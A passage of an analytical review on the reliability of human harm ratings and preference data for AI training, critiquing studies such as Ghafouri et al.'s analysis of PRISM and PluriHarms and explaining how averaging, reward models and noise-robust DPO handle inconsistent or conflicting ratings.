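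Schouten and colleagues had the three expert English annotators go back over 47 comments, correct their mistakes and classify the remaining differences. All three had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. With errors corrected and compatible answers counted as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. Most of the other differences came from readings that the annotators didn't share but accepted as valid.

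Annotators agreed less often on a comment's complete meaning, because that required them to agree on every question. All three matched fully on only 4% of comments at first, and on 43% after the same adjustments.

The follow-up covered only the 47 comments, out of 499, that all three annotators had already agreed were toxic. It didn't examine disagreements about whether a comment was toxic at all, a harder question on which the English annotators' kappa was only 0.35. The annotators were also judging their own work after seeing their colleagues' answers, which may have made them generous.

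Harm raters may similarly be answering different questions. If Leila scores the lock prompt by what usually happens and Tom by the worst thing that could happen, their ratings of 30 and 70 are compatible. A developer who averages them gets 50, which measures neither the usual harm nor the worst possible harm.

### Whether to keep the disagreement

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 about how people label data, argues that developers should stop looking for a single correct label. Some of the research it cites found that people are more likely to flag hate speech aimed at their own racial group. Other work found that men's ratings of how safe a street is miss risks that women face. In both cases, the people who disagree may know something the others don't, and a majority vote could discard it. The review also describes workers who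 give the answers they think a client wants because they are afraid of losing pay, so agreement among them is weak evidence of their values.

On this pluralist view, a dataset should preserve the range of people's judgments. A developer could publish every rater's answers, train a model to predict how opinion divides, or fit a system to particular people or communities, as Li and colleagues tried to do. The developer would still have to decide how to combine the ratings when a system needs one rule for everybody.

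Munir and colleagues make a good case that some disagreement is worth preserving. But their review probably favours that conclusion, because terms such as "epistemic justice" and "positionality" were enough for a paper to pass the first stage of their search. Even if many disagreements reflect knowledge or values, others may come from raters who have no view. Suppose a third of raters answer by tossing a coin, and everyone else thinks a particular reply is harmless. About 17% of the ratings will still be "harmful", and a model trained to represent all the raters would reproduce a minority opinion that nobody holds.

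Davani and colleagues' data suggest that some people rate things they haven't understood. Participants could choose "I do not understand this message" instead of giving a score. In North America, Western Europe and Oceania they chose it about 6% of the time, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the region that includes China. All the comments were in English, so people in China probably didn't understand them better than people in North America did. It's more plausible that people in some places were more reluctant to say they hadn't understood, and gave a score anyway.

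The pattern of ratings on an item offers some help in recognising a real conflict. Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings*, propose an index that is high when raters gather at opposite ends of a scale and low when they cluster anywhere else:

2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

The three P's are the shares of raters who choose the low end, the high end and the middle. If two out of five people call a comment harmless and three call it very offensive, the index is 0.8. If one person chooses each end and three choose the middle, it's 0.16. Zhang and Çöltekin also found that a model could partly predict from a comment's text how widely its ratings would vary (correlations of 0.29 to 0.45), so disagreement depends partly on the comment. But a confusing comment could produce disagreement as reliably as a controversial one, and raters who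 chose between the two ends of the scale at random would also produce a high index.

A pluralist could reasonably object to letting a developer decide whose views are real. Excluding everyone who gives inconsistent answers would also exclude people like Maya, who changed her ratings of advice on safer drug use because she had learned something. Letting raters say they have no view would be safer.

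## Searching existing datasets for inconsistent harm ratings

Planned retests of harm ratings are rare, but large datasets may contain unplanned repeats, where someone scores the same chatbot reply more than once or rates two prompts that ask for nearly the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues searched two published datasets for these repeats and presented the results in 2026 at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They argue that many ratings don't reflect preferences, and that removing inconsistent raters would change the majority's harm label on 18.6% of prompts. The data show that some people rated very similar prompts quite differently, but several of the paper's headline figures don't measure this inconsistency.

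### Two datasets

One dataset is PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts. The other is PRISM, described in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour to fill in a survey and talk with 21 language models. They asked each participant to have two conversations about something important to them, two about something controversial, and two about anything they liked.

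Up to four models answered a participant's opening message. She scored each reply by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect", and the software recorded a number from 1 to 100 without showing it to her. The model whose reply scored highest then continued the conversation. It gave two replies to each of her later messages, and she scored both.

PRISM scores therefore measure how much people liked a reply, which may have little to do with harm. Kirk and colleagues also asked people how safe their favourite opening reply was and how much safety had influenced their choice. The two answers were only weakly related, so a safer reply may not have had much advantage.

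### Counting near-repeats

To find similar items, Ghafouri and colleagues used a small language model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. Two lists that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 for PRISM, but only 0.7 for PluriHarms, because nobody in that study saw the same prompt twice.

They counted a pair as inconsistent if one person's two scores differed by 15 points or more. Fifteen points is about one standard deviation of the differences in both datasets. Some tolerance is necessary because hardly anyone could put an unnumbered slider in exactly the same place twice.

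By this rule, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. But an appendix on similarity thresholds lists 43,933 pairs for PRISM at the same threshold of 0.9, with an inconsistency rate of 55%.

Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain where the extra pairs came from, but they may be pairs in which two models answered the same message. PRISM participants scored about 30,000 replies to the opening messages of 8,011 conversations, and those replies form at least 42,000 such pairs. A search that compared only the prompts would match all of them, and they would make up about 96% of the 43,933.

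The 55% is therefore probably the share of cases in which someone gave clearly different scores to different replies. That isn't inconsistency, because Kirk and colleagues asked people to say which replies were better. The same problem probably affects the claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicted herself on 56% of similar pairs, since 56% is close to the 55% for the larger pool and far from the 20% for the smaller one.

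### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues divide ratings into four types: non-attitudes, preferences constructed on the spot, measurement artifacts and genuine preferences. A measurement artifact comes from a fault in the rating process, such as a rater misreading the reply or the scale. A preference can count as genuine even if the rater hasn't fully made up her mind.

They propose telling these apart by asking again under changed conditions. A researcher can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two replies, or ask about other items that involve the same value. A rater's consistency on repeated items is the share on which she gives the same answer, or one within 15 points on a slider. Inconsistent answers to repeated items suggest a non-attitude. Answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference, and answers that change with the order suggest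 that the rater is taking shortcuts.

Developers should handle each type of rating differently. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude non-attitudes or give them less weight, improve the question where raters construct their preferences, fix the task where it produces artifacts, and train on the remaining ratings.

It's hard to tell why a rater was inconsistent, however. She may answer differently the second time because the decision was close, or because she has learned something. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap, and distinguish them by the content being rated. They treat an inconsistent answer as a non-attitude if the text gives nobody a reason to prefer a high score to a low one, and as a constructed preference if people could reasonably judge the text in several ways. The classification therefore depends on a researcher's opinion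 about whether anyone could have a view on the text.

### The 44 repeated replies

Ghafouri and colleagues looked more closely at the 44 of PRISM's 136 inconsistent pairs in which the message, the reply and the model were all identical. The scores in these pairs differed by an average of 35 points. The researchers classified 25 of the pairs (57%) as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

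In their most striking example of a non-attitude, a rater typed "Hello" and gave the same friendly reply scores of 10, 50 and 100. In a case of constructed preference, a rater gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same noncommittal answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model. She might have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other. In one of the artifacts, a rater gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that only repeated the user's question.

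The 57% comes only from the 44 inconsistent cases, so it doesn't estimate how many ratings overall are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues say they can't estimate how common non-attitudes are among consistent answers. Someone who scored the greeting at 70 every time might have cared as little about it as someone whose scores varied.

They also report that the type of content strongly predicted the classification, and take this as a sign that their categories are meaningful. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and other generic messages were non-attitudes, as were seven of the eight involving factual questions. But this pattern partly reflects how the coders classified each case, because they asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content and answered no for greetings.

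None of the 25 non-attitudes concerned a matter of opinion, ethics or politics. Only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and the coders classified three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine. So even if every classification is right, the result mostly shows that people rate small talk inconsistently, and it offers no evidence that they lack views about harm.

The repeats may not have happened at different times either. In one case the user thanked the model for its advice, and the model replied that it was glad to have offered tips on investing. It's unlikely that someone typed the same thanks in two separate conversations and got the same reply word for word. More likely, PRISM showed the rater two replies from the same model on one screen, and they happened to be identical.

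A rater in that position might score one copy and ignore the other. Kirk and colleagues noticed an unusual number of scores of exactly 50, which they attribute to people not moving the slider. Ghafouri and colleagues describe nine of the 44 cases in detail, and four of those include a score of 50. One is the "Hello" example, and another is the thanks for investment advice, which received scores of 100 and 50. If these raters skipped a question by not moving the slider, their cases count as artifacts.

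### One request in two wordings

The PluriHarms analysis is more relevant because people were rating harm. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts among the 150. One researcher judged that the prompts in three pairs made the same request in different words, and that in each of the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful than the other.

| Subject of the equivalent prompts | Raters | Average, first wording | Average, second wording | Raters who moved by over 30 points |
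|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of executives at a bank | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding security weaknesses in an app | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

In total, 47 of the 281 comparisons (16.7%) differed by more than 30 points. The bank questions lower that figure because almost everyone considered them harmless. In the other two pairs combined, 42 of 181 comparisons (23%) differed by that much.

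Both security prompts ask how to take an app apart to find its weaknesses. One asks how a security researcher would do it "without exploiting them", and the other comes from someone studying penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to test it. One rater gave the researcher's version 93 and the student's version 12. But other raters scored the student's version higher, and the two averages were only 1.1 points apart.

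This inconsistency matters less when more people rate each prompt. A developer who averaged all 90 ratings would get nearly the same score for either wording. With only one rating per prompt, the score would be much less reliable, since more than one rater in five scored the two wordings over 30 points apart.

On the reactor pair, about the same share of people changed their rating by over 30 points, but more of the changes were in the same direction. One prompt asks for steps to override the boron controls, which limit the nuclear reaction, and to ignore the alarms. The other asks for a plan to maximise power output by changing boron levels while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The average rating was 14.9 points lower for the prompt about power output, a difference too large to be explained by chance. Adding more raters wouldn't remove it. If the two requests really are equally harmful,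 the difference would be part of β, the item's own error, in Chew and colleagues' formula.

That condition is open to dispute. Maximising power output sounds like something a plant operator might want, while ignoring alarms sounds reckless, so a rater predicting who would send each prompt could reasonably expect different people. Li and colleagues also took the prompts from series that a language model had written to range from harmless to harmful, keeping at most two from each. Prompts this similar probably came from the same series, in which case the model wrote them to differ in harm.

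The security pair has a similar problem. Ghafouri and colleagues apply a rule that a prompt with a stated safe purpose should get a lower harm rating to a pair of questions about self-injury, one of which says the asker wants to avoid the risks. The phrase "without exploiting them" in the security pair also seems to state a safe purpose, but they treat those two prompts as equivalent because both mention legitimate professional work.

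Even if the prompts are equivalent, we don't know how much of the change in ratings the wording caused, because nobody rated an identical prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the change to constructed preferences, with raters reacting to surface features such as technical terms. But people also change their answers when the wording stays the same, as 23% did on a two-option question in Jenke and King's surveys. The security ratings look much as they would if the wording had no effect and a fair number of raters were unsure.

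### Prompts that should differ

In all four pairs where Ghafouri and colleagues expected a difference, the prompt they considered more harmful had the higher average rating. For example, raters gave an average of 28.4 to a question about how a school records grades and 51.1 to one about which personal details it keeps on its pupils. In 31 of 392 comparisons (7.9%), an individual rater scored the supposedly less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher than the other.

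Ghafouri and colleagues interpret these reversals as probable non-attitudes. In the clearest case, one rater gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a request for a more graphic version. It's hard to think of values that would produce those scores, though Ghafouri and colleagues accept that the rater may have confused the scale. Other reversals are easier to explain. On the self-injury pair, 11% of raters gave a clearly higher score to the question that stated a safe purpose, possibly because they suspected the purpose was a cover story.

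These pairs also inflate the original estimate that 36% of PluriHarms comparisons were inconsistent, because it included every gap of 15 points or more, even between prompts that were supposed to differ. In 106 of the 240 comparisons counted as inconsistent, the rater separated the two prompts in the expected direction. This breakdown uses the definitions in the paper's appendix, which fit its totals better than those in the main text. Under the stricter count, which includes only gaps of over 30 points on equivalent prompts and clear reversals on the others, 78 of 673 comparisons (11.6%) were inconsistent.

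Ghafouri and colleagues also ran a small survey in which 15 people rated two pairs of reworded harm prompts. The average rating for a pair shifted by 17.7 points, but only about 13% of participants, presumably two people, changed their ratings by 15 points or more on either pair. These figures are hard to reconcile. Given the reported spread, one pair's average must have shifted by at least 25 points. That could happen only if nearly all of the other 13 people changed their ratings by almost 15 points in the same direction and the two changed theirs by nearly the whole scale.

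### Removing inconsistent raters

Seven pairs of prompts are too few to rank 100 raters by consistency, so Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure for their claim about majority labels. They had three language models sort the prompts into 36 harm themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and kept only the labels on which all three models agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

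inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in a random set of her ratings

Each random set contains as many prompts as the theme. A ratio close to 0 means she rates everything within the theme alike, while a ratio of 1 means her ratings vary as much within the theme as they do in general. Ghafouri and colleagues treat low ratios as evidence of stable preferences and ratios around 1 as a sign that her preferences are weak or absent.

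This would make sense if the prompts in a theme were similarly harmful, but Li and colleagues designed the dataset to run from harmless to severe. A rater who notices the difference between a mild and a severe prompt on the same theme will therefore have a higher ratio.

Suppose Ruth and Sam each rate six prompts about drugs (two mild, two moderate and two severe) and six harmless questions on other subjects. Both give every harmless question a 0. Ruth gives the drug prompts 90, 90, 95, 95, 100 and 100, while Sam gives them 10, 10, 50, 50, 90 and 90.

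| | Variance, drug prompts | Variance, all 12 prompts | Inconsistency ratio | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 20 | 2,470 | 0.01 | 47.5 |
| Sam | 1,280 | 1,264 | 1.01 | 25 |

Ruth's ratio is almost as low as possible, while Sam's is what we would expect from random answers. But Sam has put the prompts in a sensible order, and each of them might repeat their ratings exactly a month later. The measure doesn't include repeated answers, so we can't use it to check whether they would.

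The formula compares each rater's scores with her own other scores, so a rater who scored all 150 prompts highly, including the harmless ones, wouldn't automatically get a low ratio. People like Ruth, who rate anything on a dangerous subject near the top of the scale, are more likely to get one because their ratings have little room to vary within a theme. Their average ratings also tend to be high.

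Raters with below-median ratios rated harm 13.19 points higher on average than the other raters did, and across all raters the correlation between the ratio and the average rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards permissive judgments. But the measure itself would produce a correlation in this direction if some raters judged mainly by subject and others mainly by severity, which could account for much of the result. Finding out whether permissive raters are also less stable would require a real retest.

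The ratio isn't much of a personal trait either. In a statistical model of the ratios, differences between harm themes accounted for more than four times as much variance as differences between raters, as one would expect if some themes contain a wider range of severity than others.

The 13-point figure is the gap between the two halves of the group, although the abstract presents it as the effect of filtering out inconsistent raters. If the halves are equal in size, the overall average lies midway between them, so keeping only the low-ratio half would raise the average rating by about 6.6 points.

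The 18.6% has a similar problem. In the simulation behind it, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and took a majority vote, with 50 as the cutoff between harmless and harmful. Drawing only from the low-ratio raters changed the label on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) compared with drawing from all raters, and drawing only from the high-ratio raters changed it on 11 (7.3%).

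Together those make 28 prompts, or 18.7%, so the published figure appears to be their sum. But a developer who removes the inconsistent raters would see only the 17 changes. The other 11 come from removing the consistent raters instead. The paper's closing discussion also attributes the change to removing "only the most inconsistent annotators", but the simulation removed half of all annotators.

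Some of the 17 labels would probably have changed if the researchers had removed half the raters at random. On a prompt where 52 people out of 100 say "harmful", a random 50 of those 100 could easily have a majority for "harmless". If the prompts were spread evenly between unanimous "harmless" and unanimous "harmful", removing a random half would change about six labels in 150. It would change more in a dataset with many borderline prompts, which PluriHarms contains by design. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report a comparison with random removal, or test whether choosing strict raters on some other basis would change as many labels.

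### Inattention, scope and cost

The simplest explanation for inconsistent ratings is that people weren't paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies vary with content and wording, and persist among raters who pass attention checks and do well on clear-cut items, but they report no separate analysis of these raters. Everyone in PluriHarms had passed the checks, which gives the reply some support, but a person can pass a few checks and still misread one prompt in 150. In PRISM, the scores of exactly 50 suggest that inattention was at least part of the cause.

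Ghafouri and colleagues also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted a rater's inconsistency ratio, and that the ratios didn't separate raters into a consistent group and an inconsistent one. They conclude that developers can't solve the problem by screening out certain kinds of people. They may be right, but this evidence depends on the ratio and so has the same faults.

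They concede that nobody knows how common these inconsistencies are in the data developers use, and that filtering raters may not improve the trained model. They respond to the objection that developers now rely less on human ratings by arguing that human judgments still shape safety training and evaluation. They also doubt that a better statistical model of rater error would be enough, since it would still have to distinguish a weak preference from no preference.

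Ghafouri and colleagues mainly recommend that developers check whether ratings are stable before deciding how to combine them. This advice doesn't depend on any of the disputed figures. For the simplest check, they suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, preferably in a later session and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 repeats at $0.50 each add $250 to a $5,000 project. A developer could also reword some of the items, at a higher cost.

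The same check would have helped with PluriHarms. If each rater had seen both reactor prompts and both security prompts a second time, the researchers could have measured how many people's ratings moved by over 30 points when the wording stayed the same, and compared that with the 22% and 24% whose ratings moved that much when the wording changed.

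## What averaging and reward learning can recover

Developers usually average several people's harm ratings, or fit a reward model to thousands of them, and hope that the flaws in individual ratings will cancel out. Some flaws do, but others remain however many ratings a developer collects. A group can also produce misleading scores even when every rater is perfectly consistent.

### Averaging random errors

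The Spearman-Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910, shows how averaging many questions makes one person's score more reliable. It works just as well for averaging ratings from many people. The formula starts from the reliability of a single rating, meaning the share of the variation in ratings that reflects true differences. Those are differences between people in psychological testing, but in labelling the true score belongs to the item, as Chew and colleagues point out.

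A reliability of 0.4 therefore means that 40% of the variation in single ratings comes from differences between items in how raters generally see them. The other 60% depends on who gave the rating and when. Averaging independent raters keeps the 40% and divides the 60% by the number of raters. Three raters bring the reliability to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67, and 30 bring it to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.02), or 0.95. Averaging can help even with contentious data. In PluriHarms, features of the prompts explained about 27% of the variance, so a single rating had a reliability of at least roughly 0.27. An average over all 100 raters would reach 0.97, and a second panel from the same population would put the prompts in almost the same order.

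But a steady average doesn't show that any one person holds the value it seems to express. Suppose 1,000 raters have no settled view about whether a reply on lock-picking is harmful. Each answers from the first consideration that comes to mind. They all draw on the same news stories and films, and 70% of the considerations they find there make the reply seem harmful. About 700 raters will call it harmful this month and about 700 next month, give or take 15 or so, yet about 42% of all the raters will have changed their answer. The average is steady because the supply of considerations is steady, and it would change if news coverage changed. It might predict how the public would react to the reply, but only retesting individuals could show whether anyone's rating reflects a lasting commitment.

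### Errors that raters share

Averaging does not remove an error that every rater makes. A prompt might average 50 if it were worded neutrally, with individual ratings typically 25 points away from that. The random error of the average is 25 divided by the square root of the number of raters, so with 100 raters it is 2.5 points. But if the actual wording raises everyone's rating by 15 points, roughly the gap between the two reactor prompts, adding raters moves the average toward 65 instead of 50.

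| Raters | Random error of the average | Shared error | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 15 | 29.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 15 | 15.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 15 | 15.0 |

(The total error is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors.) The first 99 extra raters nearly halve the error. The next 9,900 barely reduce it, but they make the developer more confident. The right answer is 50, but the usual margin of error runs from about 60 to 70 with 100 raters and from 64.5 to 65.5 with 10,000.

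Reliability figures don't reveal this, because a shared error that varies from item to item looks the same as a true difference between items. Suppose only 25 of the 40 percentage points in the earlier example reflect how harmful raters think the items are, and the other 15 come from wording that affects all raters alike. The average of 30 raters still has a reliability of 0.95, but only 60% of the variation in those averages reflects harm (0.25/0.42). An unlimited number of raters would raise that to 62.5%.

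One of Chew and colleagues' analyses has the same limitation. It counted a label in their sentence-pair data as an error if it differed from the consensus, so it missed any misreading that all the raters shared. Errors varied much more between items than between raters or rounds of labelling (variances of 0.55, 0.09 and 0.05), and ambiguous items had by far the most errors.

Fatigue can cause random or systematic error. Raters' lapses mostly cancel out if they tire at different times and on different items, but may not if a whole team works through the same disturbing prompts at the end of a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained strain could push many raters in one direction, for example towards replies that comfort the user immediately.

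In one illustration, raters make 20% of comparisons under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of reply. If they would otherwise split evenly, that reply's share rises from 50% to 53%, which adds about 0.12 to its score lead in a Bradley-Terry model. Reinforcement learning can magnify this change. In the ideal case, the added 0.12 multiplies the odds of producing that reply over the other by e^(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a weak penalty of 0.1, the odds more than triple.

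The average is also less precise when raters work in teams. In a hypothetical case where 1,000 raters work in teams of 200 and teammates' answers correlate at 0.1, the average is only about as precise as one from 48 independent raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of psychological strain among content moderators but have no direct evidence that such strain alters preference ratings. They propose checking whether choices drift during a session or after a run of sensitive prompts.

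### Majorities that go in circles

Raters' rankings can be impossible to summarise even when the raters make no errors. Suppose Amir, Beth and Cleo each rank three replies. One reply gives away a private address, one tells a demeaning joke and one explains how to pick a lock.

| | Least harmful | Middle | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Address | Joke | Lock |
| Beth | Joke | Lock | Address |
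| Cleo | Lock | Address | Joke |

Two of the three raters find the address less harmful than the joke, two find the joke less harmful than the lock-picking, and two find the lock-picking less harmful than the address. The majority judgments form a cycle, even though each rater's ranking is coherent and would stay the same on any retest. Such cycles arise most easily when replies do harm in different ways, because raters can then rank the kinds of harm differently.

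A Bradley-Terry model gives each reply a single score. If raters compare every pair equally often, each reply wins half its comparisons, so all three get the same score. The model then predicts an even split on every pair, although the real splits are two to one. A crowd that found the replies equally harmful would produce the same scores.

Comparing some pairs more often than others produces a winner. If raters compare the address with the joke ten times as often as either other pair, the address gets the best score, and the model predicts that 57% of raters will find it less harmful than the lock-picking, though only a third do. If the developer had instead bought more comparisons of the joke with the lock-picking, the joke would have scored best.

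### How a reward model counts votes

Reward models usually receive the replies as input, but no information about the people choosing between them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's identity, her mood or the question she was answering. They proved that when there is hidden context, standard training ranks replies by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often people prefer it to the others.

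The proof assumes that data is unlimited, that every pair of replies is compared equally often, and that the model can give each reply any score. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. A reply with more wins therefore gets a higher score, regardless of which raters preferred it.

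The example below applies the numbers from Siththaranjan and colleagues' proof to three replies about taking a drug at a party. Reply A gives detailed safety advice, B gives a general warning, and C refuses to answer. Each of 100 raters has a private score for each reply, and a higher score means less harmful.

| | Raters' private scores | Average score | Share preferring it to each other reply | Borda count |
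|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 people give 10, 40 give 0 | 6.0 | 60% over B, 60% over C | 60% |
| B | 90 people give 3, 10 give 1 | 2.8 | 40% over A, 90% over C | 65% |
| C | Everybody gives 2 | 2.0 | 40% over A, 10% over B | 25% |

A has the highest average, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the reward model ranks B first because B beats C by such a wide margin. It predicts that 54% of raters will prefer B to A, when only 40% do. If the developer had left out the refusal, A would have ranked first. Reward models can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head, which *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists among the known weaknesses they inherit from Borda.

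B may be a reasonable winner, because forty people thought A was the worst of the three replies, and a developer of a general-purpose assistant may prefer a reply that few people strongly oppose. But the developer never chose to rank replies this way, and may mistake the scores for a measure of average harm.

Borda also rewards insincere rankings. A's 60 supporters all prefer B to C, but if they claimed to prefer C to B, B's count would fall to 35% and A would win. Anonymous workers paid by the task have little reason to coordinate like this. An organised group with a stake in the model's behaviour might, and its ratings would then reflect its tactics rather than its judgment of harm.

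Comparisons between two replies don't record how strongly raters prefer one. Suppose every rater scores reply A at 0. In one crowd, half the raters score reply B at 3 and half at −1, so it averages 1. In another crowd, half score B at 1 and half at −3, so it averages −1. Both crowds split evenly when they compare A with B, so no algorithm that sees only the comparisons can tell which reply is better on average, even with unlimited data.

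Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that standard training still ranks replies by their true averages if hidden context adds the same kind of random, independent noise to every reply. This result covers a crowd whose members all waver slightly about every reply, but it wouldn't cover raters who waver more over ambiguous replies than over plain ones.

They tested a real case of hidden context with Anthropic's data, in which some workers had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmful one. The test used jailbreaks, prompts meant to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on the harm data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 3.7% of the time, but was useless at judging helpfulness. Training on both kinds of data raised the figure to 25.1%. They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each reply, and judged replies by the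 bottom of the range. This cut the figure to 13.4% and made the model only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. A wide range shows that the choices conflict, but the conflict could equally come from two different tasks, two groups of raters who disagree, or one group whose choices are inconsistent.

### One pair of ratings, many explanations

Knowing who gave each rating would solve some of these problems, but it wouldn't show which of a person's answers express her values. Ines gives a reply about disabling a smoke alarm a harm rating of 80 in the morning and 30 in the afternoon. Several accounts of her fit both ratings exactly:

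| What she really thinks of the reply | Why she answered 80, then 30 |
|---|---|
| Seriously harmful (80) | She was tired in the afternoon and clicked carelessly |
| Slightly harmful (30) | A news report about a fire had alarmed her that morning |
| Moderately harmful (55) | Each answer missed by 25 points at random |
| Worse in the morning than in the afternoon | She made no error, and her standard depends on the hour |
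| Nothing in particular | She picked numbers to finish the task |
| The opposite of what she answers | She reliably rates against her own values |

More data can't settle the matter by itself, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into values and a "planner", which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases and mistakes. For any behaviour and any values, there is a planner that connects the two, because a planner can ignore the values and simply produce the behaviour. So even if a developer could predict every rating Ines would ever give, any account of her values would remain possible.

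Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and found that some absurd accounts are among the simplest. In one, Ines is perfectly rational and values only giving exactly the ratings she gives. In another, she values nothing. Simplicity can't rule out the last row of the table either, because reversing a sensible account's values and its planner takes only two minus signs.

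They also argue that a sensible account of a person is more complicated than these, since it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies. This claim is a conjecture, and the result about simplicity requires a reasonable programming language, which nobody has defined precisely. The basic theorem doesn't depend on the conjecture or on such a language.

The theorem doesn't rule out people working out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can do this because they share assumptions about what counts as rational, which observation alone can't supply. In their example, Alice calls Bob's bet in a game of poker. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and infer from his confidence that he does. We could tell which if we could see whether she was working out the odds or studying Bob. Asking a rater for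 her reasons serves a similar purpose, if we assume she reports them accurately.

Choosing an estimate for Ines also requires assumptions. If her errors are random and equally likely in both directions, the best estimate is 55. If rested judgments count for more than tired ones, and she was tired in the afternoon, it is closer to 80. A developer can check whether she was tired, for instance from her working hours, but no observation can establish that her rested judgment should count for more. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of premise a normative assumption.

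Somebody always has to make an assumption about the errors in a person's ratings. A developer who averages Ines's two ratings has assumed that the errors are random, usually without saying so. It would be better to ask Ines, who could say in advance which answer should count if hers conflict. Her opinion about this may also change. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky argued that one answer to a decision problem was rational, and some participants changed their minds. But Ines has a better claim than the developer to decide what counts as her own mistake. Whether her corrected view should govern an AI system is a separate decision, and the people affected by the system's answers have a claim to a say in it.

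### Training on unreliable ratings

Engineers can reply that a training method doesn't need to explain every wavering answer if it can keep the wavering from making the model worse. Most methods that do this assume that a correct answer exists and that raters sometimes miss it.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a correction for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Suppose a fraction ε of the choices are the wrong way round. Training normally minimises a "loss", a number that is high when the model fits a choice badly. The corrected version is

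((1 − ε) × loss for the recorded choice − ε × loss for the opposite choice) / (1 − 2ε)

This works like the earlier correction for people who give ratings they don't mean, and is just as sensitive to ε. If 62% of raters call a reply harmful, the corrected share is 65% when ε is 10%, 80% when ε is 30%, and 110%, which is impossible, when ε is 40%. At 50%, both formulas divide by zero, because choices that are wrong half the time contain no information.

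The developer therefore needs to know ε, which the guide puts at 5% to 20% for most real data. Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed 63% of the time. If they shared the same correct answers and disagreed only by mistake, ε would be nearly 25%. Counting only raters' contradictions of their own earlier ratings as errors gives about 15% in the two-week retest of offensive texts. Although the tasks differ, the comparison shows that the correction depends on whether a rater who consistently disagrees with others counts as mistaken.

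Other methods estimate how reliable each rater is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a guess about the correct answers, uses it to estimate how often each rater is right, improves the guess by giving more weight to the more accurate raters, and repeats. Suppose three raters who are right 60% of the time prefer one reply and two who are right 90% of the time prefer the other. Ignoring ties, the odds favour the second reply by (0.9/0.1)² to (0.6/0.4)³, or 24 to 1, even though a majority vote would choose the first.

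Huang and colleagues also give a comparison less weight in training when reliable raters disagree about it, although their formula never reduces the weight below half the maximum. They report that the method outperformed standard training. But they judge raters' reliability by how well they match the inferred answers, without asking anyone the same question twice. Someone who consistently recognises an antisemitic trope that the other raters miss would look unreliable, while people who shared a misreading would look reliable. They say they don't mean the inferred preference to be the single objectively correct answer, but a rater who keeps disagreeing with it still loses influence.

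Training experiments show that models can tolerate a lot of random error. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) added random numbers averaging zero to the rewards. Small amounts did little damage, and with larger amounts the model's performance fell steadily but did not collapse. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on the original labels scored 0.843 on RewardBench, a standard test of picking the better reply. They still scored 0.757 when half the training labels were replaced at random, but fell to 0.532, close to guessing, when all of them were.

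The same study also added systematic "shift noise" to the labels, and scores stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. A shift that affects all replies alike can leave their order intact, and RewardBench tests only the order, so this result need not contradict the warning about shared error. It would be riskier to assume that scores would hold up as well under a bias towards one kind of reply, such as comforting ones.

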